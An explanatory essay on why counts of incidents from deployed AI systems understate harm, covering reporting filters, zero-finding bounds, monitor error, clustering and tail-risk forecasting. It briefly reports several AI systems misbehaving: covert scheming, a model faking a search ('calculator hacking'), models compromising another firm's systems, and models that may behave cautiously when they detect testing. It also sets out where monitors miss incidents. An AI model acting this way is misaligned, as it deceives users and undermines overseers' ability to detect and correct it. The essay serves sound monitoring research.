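# Sampling and incident reporting gaps in monitoring deployed AI systems

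## How an event becomes a record, and where it can be lost

Companies that develop and sell AI systems monitor how those systems behave in real use, as do regulators, researchers and volunteers who gather press reports. Much of this monitoring produces a count of incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permissions. People then use the count as a measure of safety, which is valid only if the incidents that happened had a fair chance of being counted.

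In a hypothetical case, the dashboard for a company's customer-service chatbot shows zero incidents for June. But a software update at the start of 24 June had switched off the logger, the program that stores conversations for review, and nobody noticed until 1 July. The dashboard's zero covers both the 23 days when the monitor flagged nothing and the seven days when it had no conversations to check.

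### What a count is made of

Three quantities multiply to give the number of incidents one should expect to find on record:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × probability that an incident leaves a record

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, such as conversations, agent runs or miles driven. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same split and compares the problem to epidemiology, where investigators also face a population of unknown size and patchy reporting. Suppose the chatbot company recorded ten incidents in May and five in June. At least four different explanations would fit that drop.

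| Month | Conversations | Incidents per 10,000 | Actual incidents | Share leaving a record | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 100,000 | 2 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| June, less use | 50,000 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| June, safer chatbot | 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| June, weaker recording | 100,000 | 2 | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| June, more use and much weaker recording | 200,000 | 2 | 40 | 12.5% | 5 |

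In the last row, the number of incidents doubled while the count fell by half. Telling these cases apart requires figures for exposure and recording from a source other than the count. The company at least knows its own traffic, but outsiders mostly do not because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, usage data for most types of AI harm either does not exist or is not public.

The formula also assumes that each record stands for one real incident. False alarms and duplicate entries inflate the count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open question.

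For an automated monitor, the third factor has two parts. Coverage is the share of exposure that the monitor examines, and sensitivity is the probability that it flags an incident it has examined. (Some writers use "coverage" to mean the range of people a reporting system invites to report.) Coverage can be low in practice. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two cases that the company reported, and Anthropic's offline monitoring does not reach all of its internal usage. If that 20 percent were a random sample and the monitor flagged four in five of the incidents it examined, it would flag 16 percent of all incidents. Criminologists call crime that never enters the statistics the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* applies the term to AI.

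### Six filters

The probability that a harm leaves a record depends on several steps. In an appendix, Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a harm must pass through before it appears in a public incident database. To see how they work, suppose an insurer's chatbot tells a policyholder that she has 90 days to claim for water damage, but her policy says 30. She claims on day 60 and the insurer refuses to pay.

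An event can first be lost at detection. The conversation contains nothing that the insurer's software would flag, only a polite question and a fluent answer, so only the policyholder is in a position to notice any harm. Automated monitors miss many incidents even when the fault lies in the service itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. The total used to calculate that percentage excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

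Next, someone has to attribute the harm to an AI failure. The claims handler sees only a late form, and the policyholder may blame her own memory. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched the social network X for accounts of AI systems covertly pursuing aims of their own, warns that less technical users may not think such behaviour worth mentioning.

Suppose she does blame the chatbot. A record of what happened must still exist. The obvious one is the transcript, which stores the system's inputs, outputs and actions in that session, but if the insurer deletes chats after 30 days, it was gone before she filed her claim. Companies are often wrong about what they keep. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak, a vice-president at the security company LevelBlue, describes asking clients for logs after employees had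 used AI tools without approval. Many times, the client came back three days later and either could not find the logs or had discovered that it did not store them. Firewall records of outbound connections to AI services tend to be lost first, though they are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company. This is one investigator's experience and she gives no rates, but she calls the gap between what organisations think they log and what they do log one of the most consistent things her team sees.

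At the fourth filter, disclosure, a record is lost unless it reaches someone who passes it on. Our policyholder will probably telephone the insurer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with products told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent of the time, and a government agency 10 percent of the time. The poll covered consumer products in general, but if AI complaints follow the same route, the firm that trained the model will hear little unless the insurer tells it. Disclosure can fail among professionals too. *Scheming in the wild* names confidentiality as one reason developers inside companies do not share transcripts.

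Then a database has to capture the report. The best-known public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), work mainly from news articles, and a single refused claim doesn't make the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' own disclosures, lists this reliance on the media as its first limitation, because databases miss incidents nobody reported and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

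The last stage is scope, which is whether the event fits the database's definition. If the policyholder had reread her policy and claimed on day 20, the wrong answer would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events as incidents. The OECD uses "incident" only for listed kinds of actual harm and classifies potential harm as a "hazard". Wei and Heim use "incident" for both harm events and near misses. Legal definitions also differ.

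A reporting system that excludes near misses may lose most of its warnings. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Reported incidents may not be representative of all incidents, and the proportions for AI may be quite different. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted near-miss surveillance for AI, although older high-risk industries treat it as a standard part of detection.

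The arithmetic of six filters is harsh. Imagine 1,000 failures, with each filter letting through 70 percent of what reaches it:

1,000 → 700 → 490 → 343 → 240 → 168 → 118

If 1,000 failures go through six stages and each stage passes 70 percent, 118 reach the public database. The other 88 percent are lost, even though no single stage's loss looks alarming. At a pass rate of 50 percent, only 16 remain. A company's log and the public database can show different totals without either being misreported, because an event has to pass only the first three stages to enter a complete internal log. In the 70 percent example, the company could know of 343 failures while the database holds 118.

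Small differences in how easily types of incident pass each filter also compound across the stages. An incident with a 0.9 probability of passing each filter has a 53 percent chance of inclusion, while one with a 0.5 probability has a 1.6 percent chance. If the two types were equally common, the database would hold 34 incidents of the first type for every one of the second. Mengesha and colleagues give a US chatbot's shocking output that goes viral as an example of an incident likely to be recorded. Their example of an unlikely one is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes, where no single claimant can afford to pursue the matter.

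Losing a constant share of events distorts trends less than totals, and Mengesha and colleagues base a method for comparing successive periods on this. The comparison is reliable only if the share stays constant. If lawyers grow more cautious and the pass rate at disclosure drops from 70 to 35 percent, the database count halves to 59 even if the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Four kinds of gap

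These losses leave four different kinds of hole in the data, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Data are sparse when there are too few observations to settle the question. If a company reviews 1,000 out of a million conversations and finds no incident, those observations are sound, but 1,000 is too few to rule out a rare problem.

Delayed data will arrive, but later than the person reading the count expects. The detection delay is the time from an event to its discovery by the responsible party. The reporting delay is the time from discovery to a report to the authority, the affected party or the public. Detection can be fairly quick. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. Detection can also depend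 on an outside event. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that similar incidents at other firms then came to light which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Counts for earlier months had therefore been too low.

A censored measurement is a value known only to lie below or above some limit. Suppose a classifier scores every conversation for harm from 0 to 1, and the company saves only scores above 0.8. An analyst knows only that each unsaved score was 0.8 or less. It could have been 0.79, so entering it as zero would be an error.

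When data are missing, we have neither a value nor a limit on it, as in the week without a logger. If the logger failed for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's behaviour, the other 23 days are a fair guide to the lost seven. But the logger stopped because of a software update. If that update also made the chatbot worse, the lost week had the most incidents, and the other days are a misleading guide to it. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Analysts usually cannot tell from the surviving records alone that this has happened.

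### Who can see what

Information on deployed AI comes from five main kinds of source.

| Source | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' and operators' logs | Transcripts, agents' actions, automatic flags | The company running that part of the system |
| Usage audits | Findings from a sample of real interactions | Usually company staff; outsiders may get summary figures |
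| Reports to authorities | Events above a legal threshold | The authority, often nobody else |
| News-based databases | Press stories, court filings, public submissions | Anyone |
| Outside investigations | What researchers, journalists or affected firms can test or obtain | The investigators, and readers of what they publish |

"The company" in the first row is often several companies. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the developer that trains a model, the host that runs it on its servers and the application provider that builds the product people use. OpenAI plays all three parts for ChatGPT. When a language-learning company builds its product on OpenAI's model, that company is the application provider and receives the users' data, which the host also processes. The host has the technical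 means to spot a pattern across many products, but its customers often expect it not to look at their data, and it may have promised them privacy. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor sees every sign of harm.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may leave no central log. Matias and Zhang cite such models as part of their case for independent incident reporting. They point to a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available local models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such a worm would not show up in any developer's transcripts.

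Anyone can read public sources, but they contain little detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that public databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working) and its browser history. Without these, an investigator may know that an agent sent private data to a stranger but not whether it followed instructions on a malicious web page or misread its task.

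### Monitoring practice in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops with practitioners in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers to map the difficulties of monitoring AI after release. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), calls best practices, validated methods and common terminology "nascent".

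Their material is relevant to nearly every filter. Labels showing whether an output was right are often late, expensive or unavailable, so a team may not know that its system is failing. Logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure. Employees use AI services through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Workshop participants complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents", and some did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. One said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. It remained unclear who should monitor and how often; one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

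Rao and colleagues used notes from anonymous discussions, which two reviewers sorted by theme, and papers released by June 2025. This is decent evidence that practitioners see events lost at each stage. It doesn't include the share of events that get through each stage, so it can't be used to estimate the true number of events from the number recorded.

Workshop participants repeatedly complained about cost. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractical, and the data is held by several firms that do not share it. Checking outputs as they appear adds further cost. They cite a finding by Anthropic that real-time classifiers can raise the cost of running a model by over 20 percent. A company unwilling to pay for all of this can examine only part of what its systems do.

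## What a sample with few or no findings can show

Suppose a company draws 10,000 conversations at random from its chatbot's logs, reviews them all and finds no incident. The true rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If each conversation independently has probability p of containing an incident, then all n conversations in the sample are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5 percent:

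(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p)^n is about −np. Statisticians call 3/n the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials. For ten patients with no adverse event, the exact bound is 26 percent and the rule gives 30 percent. For 10,000 conversations with no incidents, both give about 3 in 10,000, and over a billion conversations that rate would mean 300,000 incidents.

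The 95 percent confidence describes the method. If the true rate is above 3/n, fewer than 5 percent of random samples of size n will contain no findings. It is not the probability that this chatbot's rate is below the bound, which would depend on what one believed about the chatbot beforehand.

The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a problem in drug regulation that comes from treating it as one. When a side effect comes to light only after a drug goes on sale, companies following official guidance assign its frequency by the rule of three, using the trials in which nobody had it. If those trials had 600 patients, they assign a frequency of 1 in 200, even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

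Analysts who need a single estimate from a zero count use other formulas. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's new models would misbehave by having them answer conversations from earlier deployments. They estimate the rate from K findings in N responses as (K + ½)/(N + 1), so zero findings in 100,000 responses gives an estimate of 0.5 per 100,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per 100,000, six times as high.

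A few findings raise the bound only gradually. One incident in n conversations gives an upper bound of about 4.7/n, two give 6.3/n and five give 10.5/n. If the company finds one incident in May's sample and none in June's, the bound falls from 4.7 to 3 in 10,000, which is very weak evidence that the chatbot improved.

### The chance of seeing a rare event

The same reasoning gives the probability that a sample contains at least one incident, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an event that happens once in a million conversations:

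| Conversations reviewed | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

If an event occurs in one of every million conversations, a company that reviews a random sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. The event would still occur about 1,000 times in a billion conversations.

Reviewers may also need to see something more than once before they recognise it as a problem. Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they audited about 700,000 sampled responses from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, finding no cases of a behaviour in a sample that size puts an upper bound of 0.43 per 100,000 on its rate. But Williams and colleagues assumed only that their audit would catch a behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They also wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any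 of up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour. Under those conditions, the lowest rate they could rule out was 2.86 per 100,000, or about 20 expected cases in the sample.

The audit found nothing new, but a behaviour just under the threshold could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion responses. There is also little evidence that the audit catches every behaviour that appears ten times in the sample, because the method has only been shown to pick up one fairly common behaviour in retrospect.

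Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses, should shift someone's beliefs. In a test of 520 prompts, a model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59 percent chance of a clean result, and a model that does so for 1 in 2,000 has a 77 percent chance. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after a clean result, give the higher rate a 44 percent probability and the lower rate 56 percent, so they have learned very little about which is correct. If the two rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result should reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent.

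Kaur also claims that finding no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than finding one, by a factor of 1.4 at the 1-in-100 rate. The arithmetic is right, but at that rate the more harmful model should have produced about five harmful outputs, so the factor compares two results that both favor the safer model. Her result for rare harms is more useful. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, and the rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000, finding no harmful outputs cannot even halve the odds of the more harmful hypothesis.

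### Monitors that make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer recognises every incident in the sample. A monitor with sensitivity s flags only a share s of incidents, so if incidents occur at rate p and the monitor raises no false alarms, it flags conversations at rate ps. If it flags nothing in n conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on ps, and therefore 3/(ns) on p. With no flags in 10,000 conversations, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3.75 in 10,000 at a sensitivity of 80 percent and 15 in 10,000 at 20 percent. The higher rate would mean 1.5 million incidents in a billion conversations.

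*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined how thoroughly an automated quality gate checked their own company's food-ordering agent. The gate had passed all 100 conversations in a batch of simulated orders, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same batch.

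The gate caught none of the 23 defects, so its finding of zero doesn't show that fewer than about 3 percent of conversations were faulty. That figure assumes the gate catches every fault, and the upper bound, 3/(ns), grows without limit as s approaches zero. The gate missed the defects because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a hard-coded rule. A language model was also grading the conversations, and in a set of 220 it wrote notes on suspected bugs in 125, but nobody had connected those grades to the gate. This is one small company's system, so the numbers don't carry over to other monitors, though the same kind of missing connection could occur in any of them.

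Most automated monitors also raise false alarms. Specificity, c, is the probability that the monitor correctly leaves a harmless conversation unflagged. The flags are then a mixture of real incidents and mistakes:

flag rate = s × true rate + (1 − c) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

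true rate = (flag rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. They estimate s and c from a calibration set labeled by both people and the AI judge.

For realistic error rates, take *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 0.871, and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968. Suppose an incident monitor has the same error rates and flags 500 of 10,000 conversations:

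(0.05 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.018 / 0.839 ≈ 0.0215

That is about 215 incidents. The monitor caught 187 of them and raised 313 false alarms.

Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The sample contains about one incident and 320 false alarms. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 18 in either direction by chance, so nobody could tell from the total whether it included a real incident. About half the time, the monitor will flag fewer than 320 conversations, and the formula will return a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. This is a sensible convention, but here it would give zero whether or not an incident had occurred.

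Reviewing more conversations reduces the chance variation, but the specificity is still an estimate. It is based on three mistakes in 94 pairs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent. At 1 percent, 320 flags imply about 250 incidents, and at 3.2 percent or more they imply none. By the rule of three, people would have to label 30,000 harmless conversations and find no false alarms to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

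The correction also becomes unreliable when s + c is close to 1, because the monitor then flags incidents and harmless conversations at nearly the same rate and the formula divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration set for several models assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. That assumption seems doubtful for a new model that fails in new ways.

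For rare incidents, it is usually better to have people check every flag. This takes about 320 reviews in the example and removes the false alarms, so the simpler bound of 3/(ns) applies again. The company still has to estimate s, which it can do only by also checking some unflagged conversations.

### Conversations that resemble each other

In all of these formulas, n counts independent draws. If a company reviews 20 conversations from each of 500 users, it has 10,000 conversations but less than 10,000 conversations' worth of evidence, because one person tends to ask for similar things in similar ways. The design effect measures the loss:

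design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per user, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike a user's conversations are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations from different users, and 1 if they all have the same outcome. Dividing n by the design effect gives an approximate effective sample size. The values of ρ below are invented.

| 10,000 clean records | Design effect | Effective size | Upper bound |
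|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation from each user | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 20 from each of 500 users, ρ = 0.1 | 2.9 | 3,450 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 runs from each of 10 agent swarms, ρ = 0.5 | 500.5 | 20 | 14% |

Agents in a swarm may share instructions, tools and messages, so if one behaves well the others probably do too. In the last row, 10,000 clean runs provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones.

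A simple random draw from millions of users rarely picks the same person twice, so it mostly avoids this problem. The problem arises when a company samples whole accounts or the full logs of one swarm. Analysts also can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because every record in it has the same outcome. They have to take ρ from past incidents or assume the worst case of ρ = 1, which amounts to counting each user or swarm once.

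Testing before release can also produce clustering. Kaur's formulas assume roughly independent trials, but Kaur notes that a model might detect that it is being tested and follow a single cautious policy throughout. More prompts would then add little information.

### Choosing what to review

A company need not give every conversation the same chance of review. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations, in 100,000 of which an agent can move money, and the company can afford 10,000 reviews. A simple random sample will include about 100 of the payment conversations. A stratified sample divides the conversations into groups and draws a set number from each, here 5,000 payment conversations and 5,000 ordinary ones. If every reviewed conversation is clean, the number of incidents that could remain is:

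| Design | Payment conversations | Ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | up to 3,000 | up to 3,000 |
| Stratified, half from each | up to 60 | up to 5,940 |

The stratified sample is 50 times better on payments and half as good on everything else, so it is an improvement only if the company is right that payment incidents are the serious ones.

Findings from a stratified sample need to be weighted before they are added up. The inverse-probability weight is one divided by a conversation's chance of selection, so each reviewed payment conversation stands for 20 and each ordinary one for 1,980. If reviewers find three payment incidents and one ordinary incident, the estimated total is 3 × 20 + 1 × 1,980 = 2,040. Ignoring the weights and scaling up 4 in 10,000 would give 4,000. But nearly all of the 2,040 comes from the one ordinary conversation, and the estimate would have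 been 60 if the sample had missed it.

Risk-weighted sampling gives each conversation its own chance of selection, for instance in proportion to a classifier's risk score. Reviewers find more incidents per review if the scores are good. The estimate weights each sampled conversation by the inverse of its selection probability, so when the scores are bad, the few incidents with low scores get very large weights and make the estimate unstable. Giving some conversations no chance of selection is worse, because weighting cannot account for them. The method also does not work for samples that reviewers picked by instinct, because their selection probabilities are unknown.

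In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) limit how much any one conversation can count by reserving part of the sample for ordinary random draws. If a fifth of the draws are reserved this way, no conversation counts for more than five times what it would in a simple random sample. This makes the test slower, because most of the reserved draws land on conversations that look safe.

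### Extrapolating to events outside the sample

The methods above put limits on what a sample may have missed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model's answers vary at random, so a query it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. A query's elicitation probability is their term for the chance that it gets a harmful answer. This probability shows how likely harm was even when the sampled answer was safe, which a single answer cannot show.

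Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking one answer per request can miss harmful requests that succeed on other attempts. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they took only the model's most likely answer to each request, 1.6 percent of the requests succeeded. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each, 74 percent succeeded at least once.

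To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred or a thousand queries and keep the ten highest. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Under extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the high-score end of this plot is close to a straight line for many distributions. Extending the line from the top 1 in 1,000 to the top 1 in 100,000 forecasts the worst query in a deployment 100 times larger. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the earlier detection formula with a separate probability for each query.

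When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all settings, their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. These forecasts improve on reporting that nothing happened, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe because they may be wrong by a factor of 50.

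The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. This is a concern because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt when an attempt fails, and their experiments stopped at deployments about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the line to continue further, but nobody has checked whether it holds over a factor of a million, such as from 1,000 queries to a billion.

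I think the most fragile assumption is that the rare failures belong to the same curve as the visible ones.

Suppose 1 query in 100,000 uses an unusual file format that reliably makes an agent delete data. The failure would happen about ten times in a million queries, but a test of 1,000 queries has a 1 percent chance of including such a query. In the other 99 percent of tests, the ten highest failure probabilities come from unrelated queries, so the line through them gives no information about the file format.

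Jones and colleagues mostly used stand-ins for the probability of a harmful answer, such as the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers per query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability itself with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. This is risk-weighted sampling applied to answers instead of conversations. It matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Most outside monitors can't use it because it requires access to the model's internals, and someone still has to supply the right queries.

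All of this concerns harms that someone has already defined. For unknown kinds of failure, Li and colleagues build on the Good–Turing estimator, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see. It uses the number of types seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be a new type. If 40 of 1,000 sessions each contained a failure type seen nowhere else, that chance is about 4 percent for the next session. Their method gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it. An ordinary 95 percent bound loses its guarantee if the tester keeps checking and stops at the first good result, because each check is another chance to be wrong.

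One test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge and a clustering program had identified 538 types of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new type was below 10 percent. A version with a cheaper, less accurate labeller needed only 896 fully checked labels but 8,943 sessions, and its guarantee holds only if every true failure has some chance of a full check. The results also depend on how finely failures are divided into types, because new types stop appearing sooner when the types are broader.

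Even a large sample of the right conversations can give a bad forecast if the test conditions differ from real use. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product, and a larger sample from the same simulation would not have corrected those errors.

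## Readings below a threshold, late reports and missing records

A larger sample also helps little when a monitor cannot detect small values, when reports have not yet arrived, or when some records no longer exist. Chemists, insurers and epidemiologists faced these problems long before anyone monitored AI, and they developed most of the remedies.

### The smallest amount a monitor can detect

Most instruments give a reading even when there is nothing to measure. A radiation counter clicks in an empty room, and an AI monitor flags harmless conversations. To find out whether a sample is radioactive, a laboratory counts the clicks from the sample and from a blank over the same length of time, then subtracts the blank's count from the sample's. If the blank gives 100 counts and the sample gives 115, the laboratory has to decide whether the extra 15 come from the sample or from chance.

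Until 1968 chemists had no agreed definition of "detection limit". Lloyd Currie, a chemist at what is now NIST, applied eight published definitions to the same simple radioactivity measurement. The results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to NIST's short history of Currie's paper (both are titled *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*).

Part of the trouble was that chemists used one term for two quantities, which Currie separated. The decision level, L_C, is the net reading above which a laboratory reports a detection. The detection limit, L_D, is the smallest true amount that will reliably produce a reading above L_C. A laboratory compares each result with L_C and uses L_D to describe, before taking any readings, what the method can detect.

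Both formulas come from the chance variation in counts. A random count that averages B has a standard deviation of √B, so the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of √(2B). Chance alone pushes a difference more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero about 5 percent of the time. A laboratory that accepts 5 percent false alarms therefore sets

L_C = 1.645 × √(2B) = 2.33√B

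If it also accepts a 5 percent chance of missing a real signal, the true amount must lie about as far again above L_C, plus a little because larger signals vary more:

L_D = 2.71 + 4.65√B

For B = 100, L_C is about 23 counts and L_D about 49. The reading of 15 is below L_C, so the laboratory has not detected anything. But a true signal of 40 counts would give a reading of 15 or less about 5 percent of the time, so the sample could well contain far more than 15 counts.

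Suppose an AI monitor raised 100 flags, all false, in the week before a software update and 115 in the week after, with the same traffic. The company cannot conclude that the update caused any incidents, but it also cannot rule out 40 new ones. Currie also defined a determination limit, the smallest amount a laboratory can measure to within a chosen error. The company would need about 200 new incidents to measure their number with an error of 10 percent.

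With no background, any count is a detection, and the detection limit L_D is an expected 3 counts because a Poisson count with a mean of 3 has about a 5% chance of being zero. The 3 in the rule of three comes from the same calculation.

These formulas assume that the background varies only by chance. EPA's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2004), a chapter of a US laboratory manual, says that the formula for L_C works well when the blank count is 100 or more. When the blank averages 0.69 counts, it gives false detections more than 25 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. If the background also drifts between measurements, the laboratory has to measure the drift, for which the manual recommends at least 20 blanks.

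An AI monitor's false flags probably vary by more than chance, because one user or one popular topic can set off dozens. It would be safer to measure the variation over 20 ordinary weeks than to estimate it from the square root of one week's count. If those weekly totals had a standard deviation of 25 instead of 10 (√100), L_C would be 42 flags instead of 23.

Currie later toured laboratories for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, and found some that used the detection limit as their decision level. This almost eliminates false alarms, but a sample exactly at the detection limit goes undetected 50 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. An AI team would make the same mistake if it ignored every rise smaller than 49 flags because its monitor reliably detects a rise of 49.

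### Averages that include "less than"

The textbook chapter *Methods for Data Below the Reporting Limit* gives the example of a factory that must show that the average copper concentration in its wastewater is within the legal standard. The laboratory reports many of the samples only as "less than" its reporting limit. The average meets the standard when the factory counts those samples as zero, but exceeds it when the regulator counts them as equal to the reporting limit.

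The chapter also gives a set of twelve readings with two limits, which can happen when two laboratories pool their results:

<1, <1, <1, 5, 7, 8, <10, <10, <10, 12, 16, 25

The average depends on what the analyst does with the six non-detects.

| Treatment of each non-detect | Mean |
|---|---|
| Enter zero | 6.1 |
| Enter half the limit | 7.5 |
| Enter the limit | 8.8 |
| Delete it | 12.2 |

If every non-detect is below its limit, the true mean of the twelve samples is between 6.1 and 8.8. Replacing each non-detect with half its limit gives a mean within that range, but the choice of half is a guess. Deleting the non-detects gives a mean well outside the range.

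The Kaplan–Meier method narrows the range by using the measured values as a guide to the unmeasured ones. Medical statisticians developed it for patients who are still alive when a study ends, so their survival times are known only to be "greater than" some number. Helsel (2005), in *More Than Obvious*, points out that such methods work equally well for values known only to be "less than" some number.

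At first each of the twelve readings has a weight of 1/12. A "<10" could belong anywhere among the six lower readings, so the method shares out its weight equally among those six. The readings 5, 7 and 8 end up with a weight of 1/8 each, and the three readings of "<1" have 3/8 between them:

(12 + 16 + 25)/12 + (5 + 7 + 8)/8 + 3/8 × (a value from 0 to 1) = 6.9 to 7.3

The method assumes that the samples sent to the less sensitive laboratory were like the others. It also needs some measured values below the highest limit. With a single limit there are none, and *Attempt of Bayesian Estimation from Left-censored Data* notes that the method then gives the same mean as entering the limit for every non-detect. It would therefore add nothing for a company that saves only classifier scores above 0.8.

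Maximum likelihood can handle a single limit, but it needs an assumption about the shape of the whole distribution. Environmental scientists often choose the lognormal, a curve with many small values and a long tail of large ones. For each candidate curve, the method calculates how probable the twelve readings would be. A measured value contributes the height of the curve at that value, f, and a non-detect contributes the area under the curve below its limit, F:

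likelihood = f(5) × f(7) × f(8) × f(12) × f(16) × f(25) × F(1)³ × F(10)³

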